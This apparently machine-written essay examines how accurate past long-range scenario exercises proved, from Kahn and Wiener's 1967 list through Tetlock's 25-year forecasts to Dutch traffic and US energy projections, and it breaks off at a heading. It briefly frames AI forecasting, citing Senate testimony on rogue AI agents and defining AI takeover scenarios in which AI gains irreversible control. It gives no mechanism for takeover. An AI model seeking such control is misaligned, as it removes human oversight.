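# How well past long-range scenario exercises anticipated what happened, and what that implies for AI scenarios

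## What a scenario exercise is and what it means for one to succeed

A scenario exercise is an organised effort to describe how the future could unfold, usually to help a government, company or other organisation plan for it. Researchers and planners have published scenarios since the 1960s, many of them looking ten to fifty years ahead. Many of the target dates have now passed, so readers can compare those scenarios with what happened. The best-known early example is *The Year 2000*, published in 1967 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

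The comparison has become more pressing because legislators are hearing claims about artificial intelligence with specific dates from people who write scenarios. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 titled “Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks”. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a narrative about AI overtaking human ability. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of companies automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028, and he asked the government to intervene (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), published earlier that month, reported how members of Congress reacted when Anthropic insiders warned that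 AI could end humanity. A legislator deciding how much weight to give such claims might reasonably ask how earlier long-range work turned out, and whether AI is different enough to make that record irrelevant.

### From war games to AI narratives

*Useful global-change scenarios* (Parson, 2008) traces modern scenarios to war games, which armed forces used to plan operations, test procedures and train officers. "Scenario" became a formal term in the late 1950s at RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force. RAND researchers used it for the states of the world in which a weapons system or strategy would have to perform, according to *Looking back on looking forward* (European Environment Agency, 2009), a review of 52 studies of scenario planning. Kahn did his early work on nuclear strategy at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and turned to the long-term future in the mid-1960s.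 He and Wiener then cobbled together five years of the institute's work into *The Year 2000*, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

Companies then took up scenarios, most famously the oil company Shell, and the number of firms using them rose quickly between 1974 and 1981. Most practitioners now use a technique associated with Shell. They pick the two driving forces that seem most important and most uncertain, make them the axes of a matrix, and write a story for each corner. A separate French school, *la prospective*, treats the future as the outcome of what various actors want and what their surroundings allow. Governments and international bodies adopted scenarios for climate, security and land use. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL,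 cites a survey in which more than 90% of staff in Dutch government departments and related research institutes used scenarios. The newest branch consists of narratives like *AI 2027*, in which forecasters give a dated account of AI development over the coming years.

### Terms and purposes

Specialists have never agreed on what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland, in *Defining scenario* (2018), thought one more definition would only make agreement harder, so they assembled a composite from phrases other writers had already used. To compare scenarios with events, it is enough to define a scenario broadly as a coherent description of one way the future could unfold, with or without a stated probability.

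A forecast is a claim that something will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1972 claim that carbon dioxide concentration would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The horizon of a forecast or scenario is the time between when it is made and the date it is about, so the horizon in this example was 28 years.

Writers on AI have added three terms. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named level of ability. For example, Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, a timeline with a horizon of two years and three months. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research or coding to far exceeding human ability. An AI takeover scenario is a narrative in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. A single narrative may contain all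 three, and one can be wrong while another is right. Somebody could be ten years off on the timeline and still be right that takeoff would last only months.

What a miss means depends on the scenario's purpose. Some scenarios present one story as the most likely. Kahn and Wiener did something close to this with their "surprise-free projection", a careful continuation of current trends, though they warned readers not to think it likely. They wrote that, out of a thousand things that could happen, it might have a probability of much less than one in a hundred and still be more probable than any of the other 999. So when a most-likely story as a whole fails to come true, that is weak evidence against the people who wrote it, though the same reasoning doesn't excuse misses on its individual claims.

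Other authors publish a set of alternative scenarios, as users of the Shell matrix do. They expect most of the scenarios to be wrong, and the test afterwards is whether events fell within the range the set covered.

Some scenarios are warnings, written in the hope that they will not come true. The Club of Rome's Earth4All project published a pair of scenarios called "Giant Leap" and "Too Little Too Late", and a speaker quoted on the website Resilience calls one a vision and a plan and the other "an awful warning". If people heed a warning, the events it describes should not happen. The claim to check is therefore about what would have happened if nobody had acted, which nobody can observe. A reviewer can still look for the causes named in the warning and check whether anyone took the step that was supposed to prevent the harm. Without such checks, authors could claim that their warnings had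 prevented any disaster that didn't happen.

These purposes mix in practice. Kokotajlo gave the senators odds, and in the same five minutes he proposed a way to slow the development he was forecasting, which was to cut the share of computing power that the leading companies use for AI research from around half to about 10%. He did not say whether his 50% allowed for the possibility that Congress would act on his proposal.

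### Three tests of success

*Predicting, deciding, learning* (Hulme and Dessai, 2008) proposes three tests of whether a scenario exercise has succeeded, using the national climate scenarios published in the United Kingdom between 1991 and 2002 as its example.

The obvious kind of success is predictive, meaning that the future turned out as the scenario described. Dessai and Hulme (2008), in *How do UK climate scenarios compare with recent observations?*, applied this test to four generations of the UK scenarios. Between the periods 1961–1990 and 1978–2007, central England warmed faster than most of the projections had shown, particularly in summer.

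Decision success means that people who used the scenarios went on to make good decisions. A "good" decision could be one that was sensible given what was known at the time, or one that turned out well. The European Environment Agency's summary of the test uses the second meaning. It requires decisions to have proved robust, meaning that they held up under the conditions that actually arrived. Under this test, luck can make a foolish decision count as good or a sensible one count as bad.

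A scenario exercise succeeds at learning if it engages the participants and they learn from it. O'Neill, Pulver and colleagues (2008), in *Where next with global environmental scenarios?*, point out that this test suits people who value the process of making scenarios, such as a management team that wants to find out where its members disagree. The tests of prediction and decision suit people who regard the scenario as a product, a document that strangers can use.

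Verdicts on the same scenario can differ widely, as an invented case shows. In 2000 a water company serves a city of one million people, each of whom uses 150 litres a day, and it can supply 180 million litres a day. It publishes a scenario for 2020 in which the population grows to 1.4 million, use per person stays the same, demand reaches 210 million litres a day, and the company has to cut off the water every evening from 2016. Alarmed, the directors spend heavily on meters and leak repairs.

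By 2020 the city has 1.35 million people, who use 120 litres each. Total demand is 162 million litres a day, and the taps have never run dry. The scenario does poorly on the predictive test, because its population figure was close but it was wrong about consumption and about its headline event, the evening cut-offs. It does very well on the decision test. Had use per person stayed at 150 litres, demand would have been about 202 million litres a day, well over what the company could supply, so the prediction was wrong largely because people acted on the warning. Now suppose that consultants wrote the whole scenario and the directors saw a two-page summary. The exercise fails the learning test, because twenty years later the planning department still works from a single population figure and has never asked what it would do if that figure were wrong.

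The verdicts would be different if the city's largest employer had closed in 2005 and the population had stayed at one million. Demand would have remained at 150 million litres a day even without the meters. The prediction would have failed by a wider margin, and the company would have spent money on a shortage that never came, though the directors could say with some justification that the purchase was reasonable in 2000. But if the company's own engineers had written the scenario and spent a week arguing about what would happen if the employer closed, they might have been the only people in the city who were ready for it.

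The predictive test is the easiest of the three to run, since it needs only the old document and a record of events. Evidence on decisions is scarcer. The European Environment Agency found that none of its 52 studies had thoroughly tested whether scenario work favours robust strategies by checking how the organisations that did it had fared.

### “Scenarios are not predictions”

People whose scenarios miss can reply that they were never predicting anything. The European Environment Agency's description of the method distinguishes scenarios, which concern what might happen, from forecasts, which concern what will happen. The French school can be harsher about forecasting. Michel Godet and Fabrice Roubelat wrote, “All who claim to foretell or forecast the future are inevitably liars”. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, opens a report on scenarios for the European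 Union with that line.

This reply has merit. If a town rehearses an evacuation using a story about a flood on 3 March, it has not made a wrong prediction if that day is dry. Kahn compared his own approach to describing the important horses in a race without trying to pick the winner. A horse might be important because it was likely to win or because the payoff would be spectacular if it did. Marking such a description wrong because one of the horses lost would misunderstand its purpose.

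Few long texts keep to the rule their authors announce. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future". But they also listed a hundred new technologies that they called "very likely" to arrive between 1967 and the end of the century, and said that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. They then listed 25 developments that they thought less likely, with rough betting odds, and ten radical possibilities that they did not believe would occur by 2000. These lists are forecasts, because they sort developments by how likely they were to happen before a given year.

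Muehlhauser, who weighed these passages at length, concludes that the disclaimer covers the broad scenarios that fill most of the book, and that the concrete technology claims can still be graded. A later panel judged about 45% of those hundred claims accurate. He grants that he may be misreading the book and that the list was secondary to its main purpose. His reading still seems right, because otherwise "very likely" would have meant nothing.

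Parson found a subtler form of the problem in climate work. Teams published a handful of paths for future emissions and called them "all plausible", but declined to say whether emissions were more likely to end up in the middle of the range than at its edges, or how likely they were to fall outside it. Yet calling those paths plausible already required a judgement of probability. Parson accepts the refusal when scenarios are complex stories that their users helped to write, as in a company's own planning. He thinks it is much harder to defend when a scenario is a line on a graph, read by a large and varied public that had no part in making it.

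He also observes that once a vivid scenario is in circulation, its authors can't control it or make sure that their qualifications are repeated with it. The *New York Times* ran Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline “The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination”. The headline shows how such work reaches people who will never see the caveats, though it would be unfair to hold an author to a newspaper's wording.

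A disclaimer at the front of a document therefore cannot determine whether each passage in it is a forecast. It seems fair to grade a passage as a forecast if it gives a likelihood, in figures, betting odds or words, and if an outsider could establish by some date whether the thing had happened. Some of Kahn and Wiener's items fail the second condition. For example, they listed “new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills”, and the panel of experts who later graded the list could not agree on whether that had come true.

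Anyone who uses a scenario to argue for costly action implies that the scenario has some chance of happening, even if they never state a probability, because a flood that could not happen would be no reason to build a flood wall. The implied probability may be low, since a one-in-fifty chance of a ruined city could be reason enough to build. A grader should then judge whether one in fifty was a reasonable estimate, not whether the flood happened. Anyone who cites their accurate scenarios as proof of foresight can't reasonably excuse the inaccurate ones as only stories.

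Kokotajlo's 50% is a forecast by any of these standards, but nobody will be able to mark it right or wrong at the end of 2028, because someone who gives even odds expects such events to happen only half the time. Judging such forecasters requires a long list of their claims whose dates have passed, and Kahn and Wiener left a list of one hundred.

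## Accuracy and confidence: how often long-range forecasts came true

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely. The experts worked independently on a five-point scale, which Muehlhauser reproduces: 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had materialised, 2 ("Okay") for a good one that had materialised, 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for "Oops", and 5 for "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, which gave the list a hit rate of about 45%. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that judges consider to have come true by their date.

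The panel gave its best ratings to cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and the many applications of lasers. Kahn and Wiener's four lowest-rated forecasts were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, inexpensive ground-based missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining.

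When Albright sorted the items into nine fields, about 80% of those in computing and communications had come true, and no other field did better than about 50%. He thinks this was because the underlying technologies were already getting more capable and cheaper by 1967, and those trends continued. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which produced further improvements and kept the trends going. The explanation is plausible, but Albright arrived at it after seeing the results, and a single list can't show whether forecasters who look for such trends do better in general.

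The pass mark was also stricter than it looks. If seven judges rated an item "Okay" and the eighth rated it "Not Yet", the average was 2.125 and the item failed. But an item with four "Bingos" and four "Not Yets" passed, even though half the panel thought it hadn't happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such ratings is technically inappropriate. He guesses that a better method would not have changed the overall picture much, but he could not check this without the individual ratings.

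### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

To judge forecasters fairly, we need to know how confident they were. A hit rate of 45% would be excellent if they had thought the events unlikely, but poor if they had been nearly certain of them. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims come true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them happen.

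The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy in one number. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. Always saying 50% is a crude baseline, a simple method against which to measure a forecaster's skill.

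Suppose that, when Kahn and Wiener agreed with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, they meant that each of the hundred claims was about 92.5% likely. Each of the 45 hits then contributes 0.075², or about 0.006, and each of the 55 misses contributes 0.925², or about 0.856. Their Brier score is

(45 × 0.006 + 55 × 0.856) / 100 ≈ 0.47

which is almost twice as bad as the score for always saying 50%.

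When a forecaster gives the same probability *f* to every item and a share *h* of the items come true, the Brier score equals *h*(1 − *h*) + (*f* − *h*)². For the whole list, the first term is about 0.25, which is the lowest score possible with a single probability. The second term, about 0.23, is the error added by overconfidence. For computing and communications alone, where 80% of items came true, the same 92.5% confidence gives a score of about 0.18, so Kahn and Wiener were only slightly overconfident in that field.

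It is unclear whether Kahn and Wiener thought each claim was more than 90% likely. They wrote that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" that it would arrive before 2000, and that they would mostly agree with these opinions. Muehlhauser admits that it is hard to imagine anyone expecting 90% of such a radical list to come true. On a milder reading, Kahn and Wiener thought that 90 to 95 of the items each had a "great likelihood", meaning something like 65% to 90%.

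He still favours the harsher reading because of the odds the book gives for its second list, of 25 less likely developments. Kahn and Wiener called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the hundred innovations on the first list must have had a probability above 83%.

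The argument assumes that the probabilities on the two lists don't overlap. Kahn and Wiener could have meant that the second list was less likely as a whole, but that its strongest items were about as likely as the weakest on the first. They were overconfident on either reading. If they gave every item 65%, the bottom of the milder range, their Brier score would be 0.29, which is worse than always saying 50%. At 90% it would be 0.45. The harsher reading also makes them much worse calibrated than ordinary people answering quiz questions. Muehlhauser cites a review of calibration studies in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of an answer to a medium or hard question were right 70% to 80% of the time.

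### How much depends on the judge

These calculations use the panel's 45%, but another judge might have reached a different figure. Hines, a futurist who teaches at the University of Houston, was surprised by how low it was and graded the hundred items himself. He found that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% were close. A more generous judge who counted those too could have reported 74%. Even that would fall short of the 83% minimum in Muehlhauser's argument, and at 92.5% confidence it would give a Brier score of 0.23, barely better than always saying 50%.

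Forecasters have more room to be generous when they grade their own work. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), Hines assessed 107 forecasts for 2025 that he, Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie had published in the 1990s, after a three-year project for 18 large organisations. The team had called 83 of them highly probable and the other 24 slightly less so. About halfway to the target date, Hines rated 71 of the 107 (66%) as "on track" and 24 (22%) as in need of "a boost". He thought eight others were coming soon and four had already happened.

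Hines compared his 66% with the 68% found by Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society. Cornish had checked 34 forecasts thirty years after a magazine published them and found that 23 had come true. Hines concluded that futurists are more accurate than people assume. But the two figures measure different things, because Hines mostly counted forecasts that he still expected to come true.

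Some of those expectations were very hopeful. One was that energy use per person in advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level by 2025. Hines wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he rated it "on track" because rising prices and a growing sense of limits might change the trend. He gave the same rating to forecasts of a global currency and of harvesting Antarctic icebergs to water dry regions, neither of which existed by the end of 2025. He also gave it to the much safer forecast that terrorism would continue to be a problem.

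Hines also asked other professional futurists to score the same list, and more than a dozen did. Their average score was 3.42 out of 5, compared with his 4.05. The gap was widest for forecasts about global management of the environment and infrastructure, where he averaged 4.50 and they averaged 3.04. Hines suspected that his colleagues were too caught up in current events, though he granted that they could accuse him of ignoring the present in hopes of a happier future. He also found that a single adjective could change a grade. He rated a forecast of "radical" improvements from artificial body parts as "on track", but said he could have made a case for "coming soon" if the word had been "incremental".

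Estimates of accuracy differ most for the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu, who writes a technology blog, assessed the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited, as it stood when Diamandis's article appeared, and put the accuracy at 7%.

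Kurzweil's record also complicates Albright's advice to look for sustained trends, because Kurzweil relied on trends more than almost anyone. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would exceed a full year. According to Luu, the rise at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide figure came from reductions in unusually early deaths, which couldn't continue at that pace. Extending a trend therefore helps only if the forecaster has measured it correctly and has some reason to think its causes will last.

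Luu found that the more accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply and had learned from earlier mistakes. This is weak evidence about what causes accuracy, because he picked those forecasters from memory, knowing that they had done well. The one perfect score in his survey went to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets. A 100% hit rate may therefore show good judgement about which questions to answer, but it is little evidence of an ability to foresee surprising events.

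### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for large studies of how forecasts made ten or more years ahead had turned out. He found a few, including one on military technology, and Open Philanthropy commissioned another from Mullins, which covered at least 400 forecasts. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them. Forecasts from the commissioned study show this difficulty most clearly.

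Many long-range forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964 forecasters expected a "central data storage facility with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet might count if "wide access" means thousands of people, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers found two sources of city populations, but neither had figures for exactly that year, and people can disagree about where a city ends.

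Few forecasters attached probabilities to their claims. In 1977, one forecaster predicted a narrow range for the average fuel economy of American cars in 2000, 27 to 29 miles per gallon. A forecaster who was 95% sure of that range should lose much more credit for a miss than one who was 40% sure. Forecasters who did express confidence usually used words like "possibly" or "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities.

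Forecasts also rarely have a baseline to be judged against. Another forecast from 1980 was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. That was about 4% too high, as the true figure was a little over 6.1 billion. But the population had been growing by roughly 75 million a year in the early 1970s, and simply extending that growth from 1975 would have given about 6.0 billion, which is slightly closer. For something like human hibernation, there was no trend to extend. Muehlhauser suggests that a poll of experts in 1967 could have served as the baseline for Kahn and Wiener's list, but he knew of no such poll.

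Forecasters often had little reason to care about being right. In 1967, forecasters predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. They may have been careful engineers, or they may have wanted governments to build more power stations, but either way they would not have expected to answer for the number 33 years later. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most high-profile long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

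Finally, the result alone rarely shows why a forecast was accurate. The 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was fairly close to the actual concentration of about 370. The forecaster may have used a good method, or the concentration may rise so steadily that almost any method would have worked. To find out which methods help, researchers would need to assign them at random to people forecasting the same things, then wait decades for the outcomes.

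Muehlhauser adds that even a sound study might not apply to his own organisation, whose staff are trained in calibration and can read research that earlier forecasters didn't have. These objections weaken the case for pessimism about long-range forecasting as much as the case for optimism. The 45% hit rate shows that two prominent forecasters trusted their own list too much, but it is weak evidence of how well a trained forecaster would do today with clear questions.

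### Twenty-five-year forecasts with probabilities attached

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, came closest to avoiding these problems. He has spent decades asking experts for probabilities and checking the results. In a 2015 book quoted by Open Philanthropy, he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone had predicted politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit. By 2022, some of his own 25-year questions had reached their end dates. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in 2023 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

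The researchers asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and confirm it with a verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked how likely various borders were to change through secession, force or negotiation. They chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, because nuclear status and borders change slowly but do sometimes change. They left out cases that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would get nuclear weapons.

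Forecasters counted as experts on a subject mainly based on how much they had worked or written on it professionally. The first group had four experts on nuclear proliferation, and the second had eleven, along with nine experts on borders. The comparison group was made up of well-educated people with expertise in other subjects.

Tetlock and colleagues also compared the forecasters with two baselines that are harder to beat than always saying 50%. One was to predict no change anywhere, and the other was to give every country the actual average rate of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows the Brier scores, where lower is better.

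| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts beat the non-experts and both baselines at 10 and 25 years. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. At the 25-year horizon, experts gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country went nuclear and 9% to cases where it didn't. The non-experts' averages were 52% and 13%. Across all horizons, when experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they didn't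 succeed by predicting danger everywhere.

Expertise did not improve forecasts about borders. Both groups beat the baselines, but at 25 years they had the same score, and the experts had given slightly lower probabilities to the changes that happened. Tetlock and colleagues tentatively suggest that this may be because scientists understand the engineering needed to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand why states break up.

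Both groups were much better calibrated than Kahn and Wiener. Miscalibration added about 0.002 or 0.003 to every group's Brier score, compared with about 0.23 for Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations on the harsher reading. The comparison somewhat favors Tetlock's forecasters, because their events were rare and 65% of their answers were zero. It still shows that people can make forecasts 25 years ahead without being wildly overconfident, at least about subjects like these.

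Most forecasters who gave an event a chance of 10% or more in the first five years raised that chance too little for longer horizons, as if they were still anchored to their first answer. An event with a 10% chance of happening in each of five independent five-year periods has a 41% chance of happening at least once in 25 years, because 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. The proliferation experts came closest to the correct arithmetic. The others may have believed the risk would decline over time, which would not be a logical error, but Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this explains the results for 1997 to 2022.

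Averaging several people's forecasts also helped, especially at 25 years. The researchers suggest that forecasters disagree at that range largely because of random error, which averaging removes, while over shorter periods some forecasters have useful information that others lack.

Economic forecasts give similar evidence on how far ahead calibration can last. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, tested simple statistical models by giving them only the data available up to some past date and comparing their forecasts with what followed. Each model produced a range that should have contained the outcome 68% of the time. For growth, inflation and productivity, several models came close to that figure in the typical country, though results varied widely between countries. Lunsford and West concluded, in a passage quoted in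 a blog post by himaginary (2026), that forecasts can be well calibrated up to 25 years ahead but not 50. Even a well-calibrated forecast may not be useful, because its range can be too wide to guide a decision.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The samples were small, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so they could not distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% one. The researchers also say they tilted the test in the forecasters' favor by asking easy questions in a placid period of history. They see the study as a reason to do better ones and do not claim to have settled whether long-range forecasting works.

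In 1997 the researchers also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The proliferation experts put it at 5% on average, and the non-experts at 13%. No such attack occurred, so the experts scored better. The researchers then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. In that case the experts scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. Because the decade happened only once, nobody can tell from these scores whether the experts had judged the risk correctly or the world had been lucky.

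## Coverage: whether the range of scenarios contained the outcome

Most sets of scenarios come without probabilities, so reviewers can't give them a Brier score. They usually check coverage instead, meaning whether the outcome fell within the scenarios' range. For example, a set that runs from 5 to 8 million cars covers an outcome of 6 million but not 9 million.

The weakness of this test is that a wide enough range always passes. Suppose a city had 10,000 primary-school pupils in 2000, with a place for each, and three consultants each forecast a range for the number of pupils in 2020. The actual number was 11,400.

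| | Range for 2020 | Highest ÷ lowest | Covered 11,400? | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 9,800–10,200 | 1.04 | No | 12,400 |
| Moderate | 8,000–12,000 | 1.5 | Yes | 4,000 |
| Very wide | 2,000–40,000 | 20 | Yes | 38,000 |

Assuming each school holds 500 pupils, a council using the narrow range would have built nothing and ended up almost three schools short. With the moderate range, it could have set aside land for four new schools and avoided long leases on four old ones. With the very wide range, it would have had to prepare for anything between closing 16 schools and opening 60, which no council can do.

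The last column scores each range on both its width and how far it missed the outcome, and lower is better. If each consultant was 80% sure of their range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside the range. The ten is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss. The very wide range scores worst even though it covered the outcome. Reviewers can rarely calculate this score for real scenarios, but they can at least report how wide the range was.

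### Dutch traffic scenarios

*Verkeersscenario's in historisch perspectief* (Annema and de Jong, 2008) compared 35 Dutch traffic scenarios from 1970 to 2000 with what happened. *De geschiedenis van de toekomst* ("The history of the future"; de Jong and Annema, 2010) extended the comparison to 42. Both studies were done at KiM, the research institute of the Dutch transport ministry. Every scenario looked at least ten years ahead and described business as usual, meaning that the government would make no great changes to its policies. The scenarios were meant to show ministers where problems would arise.

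The table shows some of the ranges, combining forecasts from different studies.

| | Range of forecasts | Highest ÷ lowest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in 1990 (millions) | 4.0–6.2 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Jobs in 2000 (millions) | 4.5–6.0 | 1.3 | over 6.5 |
| Freight on inland waterways in 2000 (million tonnes) | 460–800 | 1.7 | 315 |
| Congestion in 2000 (1990 = 100) | 94–112 | 1.2 | 141 or 169 |
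| Congestion in 2010 (1990 = 100) | 64–142 | 2.2 | 216 or 266 by 2007 |

Congestion has two outcome figures because the Dutch measure the hours drivers lose in traffic in two ways, which differ in how slow traffic must be before the delay is counted. The forecasts missed on both measures.

Forecasts made in the 1970s for 2000 were often far off. Those made in the 1980s and 1990s for 2010 seemed much more accurate, except on congestion and the use of vans and lorries. The results for 2010 are provisional, because both studies came out before the year was over and the 2008 paper extrapolated from the 2000 to 2007 trend. Annema and de Jong attribute the improvement to calmer times, better knowledge of why people buy cars, and computers. Shorter horizons probably helped too. The ministry's 1970 forecast for 2000 covered 30 years, while its 1993 and 1997 forecasts for 2010 covered only 17 and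 13. The 42 forecasts are also weaker evidence than 42 independent ones would be, because some forecasters borrowed figures from one another.

Many of the errors came from the inputs. In 1970 the ministry assumed that the country would have 18 million inhabitants in 2000, but it had about 16 million. The ministry had more or less extended post-war population growth and missed the fall in births that followed the arrival of the pill. It also assumed that the economy would grow by 4% to 4.5% a year, which would have made it 3.2 to 3.7 times as large in 2000 as in 1970. Growth averaged 2.8%, so the economy became 2.3 times as large. This is one reason the forecasts for inland waterways were so high. Forecasters also missed the shift towards services, which need less freight than industry, and the change in what barges carried, with less sand and gravel and more containers.

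Forecasters of passenger traffic tended to underestimate driving because their inputs were mostly too low. They underestimated the number of households and jobs, partly because they did not expect so many women to take paid work. Some of the low scenarios also relied on people changing their habits. One from 1977 assumed that 57% of the 6.1 million car users in 2000 would rent cars instead of owning them, but in 2006 the country had about 800 shared cars.

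Errors in a forecast's inputs can also cancel out. The ministry's 1970 forecast for road freight was fairly accurate, although it assumed too much economic growth, too little shift to services and a motorway network that the government never finished. De Jong and Annema attribute its accuracy to luck.

Congestion was the worst failure, because every scenario underestimated it and some showed it falling. Forecasters had counted on new roads, many of which the government never built, and in some cases on a rush-hour driving charge, which it never introduced. They also underestimated traffic growth. After 1986 they all used versions of one national traffic model, which overestimated how attractive drivers would find alternative routes. The range for 2010 was wide, but they produced it by varying that model's inputs, so it didn't allow for errors in the model itself.

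Annema and de Jong note, admittedly in hindsight, that extending the trend from 1985 to 1995 would have worked better. In their data, on the narrower measure of congestion, which counts only traffic slower than 50 kilometres an hour, a straight line through those two years gives an index of about 148 for 2000. That is closer to the actual figure of 169 than the highest forecast, which was 112. The same method would have worked poorly for inland waterways, where the strong growth before the mid-1970s did not last.

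Even the better forecasts could be off by tens of per cent after 10 to 20 years. The 2008 paper warned politicians against ranges in which the highest figure was less than 20% above the lowest, and the 2010 report raised that minimum to 50%. The report also found no sign that middle scenarios were more accurate than high or low ones, although policymakers tend to treat the middle one as the truth. *The History of the Transport Future* (Annema and De Jong, 2011) concluded that most of the important forecasts had not misled policymakers, even though the practice as a whole was inaccurate. That conclusion is reasonable if ministers mainly needed to know whether traffic would grow a little or a lot, but too generous if they needed to know how many lanes to build.

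### American energy forecasts

Unlike the Dutch forecasters, who erred in both directions, American energy forecasters mostly overestimated energy use. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) took a US Department of Energy graph summarising dozens of forecasts from the 1970s and added the country's actual energy use in 2000, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range.

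Actual energy use was about 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The last official forecast before the Arab oil embargo of 1973 was 201 exajoules, almost twice as much. In 1975 Dupree, who had co-written that forecast, lowered it to 172 to allow for higher prices and new government policies, but this was still 67% too high. A 1979 forecast by the economists Hudson and Jorgenson was 168.

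Craig and colleagues blame the assumption that old relationships would last. For several decades before 1973, energy use had risen in step with the size of the economy, and forecasters extended both trends. After the oil shocks, Americans used energy more efficiently, and the economy grew more slowly than before.

Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual prices in 2000 but still overestimated energy use by more than 60%, so unexpected oil prices cannot be the only reason the forecasts were wrong. Other researchers later found that forecasts of this type give the right answer only with prices several times higher than the real ones, and concluded that such models could not represent how technology improves in response to events. Dozens of forecasters had made similar assumptions about growth and efficiency, so the spread between their results greatly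 understated how uncertain the future was.

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on when it is checked. In 1963 the research organisation Resources for the Future published a forecast of energy use that was almost exactly right for 1980. Energy use had grown faster than forecast until 1970 and then more slowly, so the two errors cancelled out. The middle projection for 2000, 141 exajoules, was 37% too high.

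The physicist Amory Lovins came closest to total US energy use in 2000. His "soft path" scenario, meant to show that the country could manage with much less energy, was almost exactly right. But he had energy use falling by then, when it was actually rising by 1.7% a year, and he expected the country to have given up nuclear power and turned to renewable sources. A set of scenarios that included his would have covered total energy use in 2000, but it would have had no scenario in which Americans used that little energy and still got most of it from fossil fuels.

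### *The Limits to Growth*

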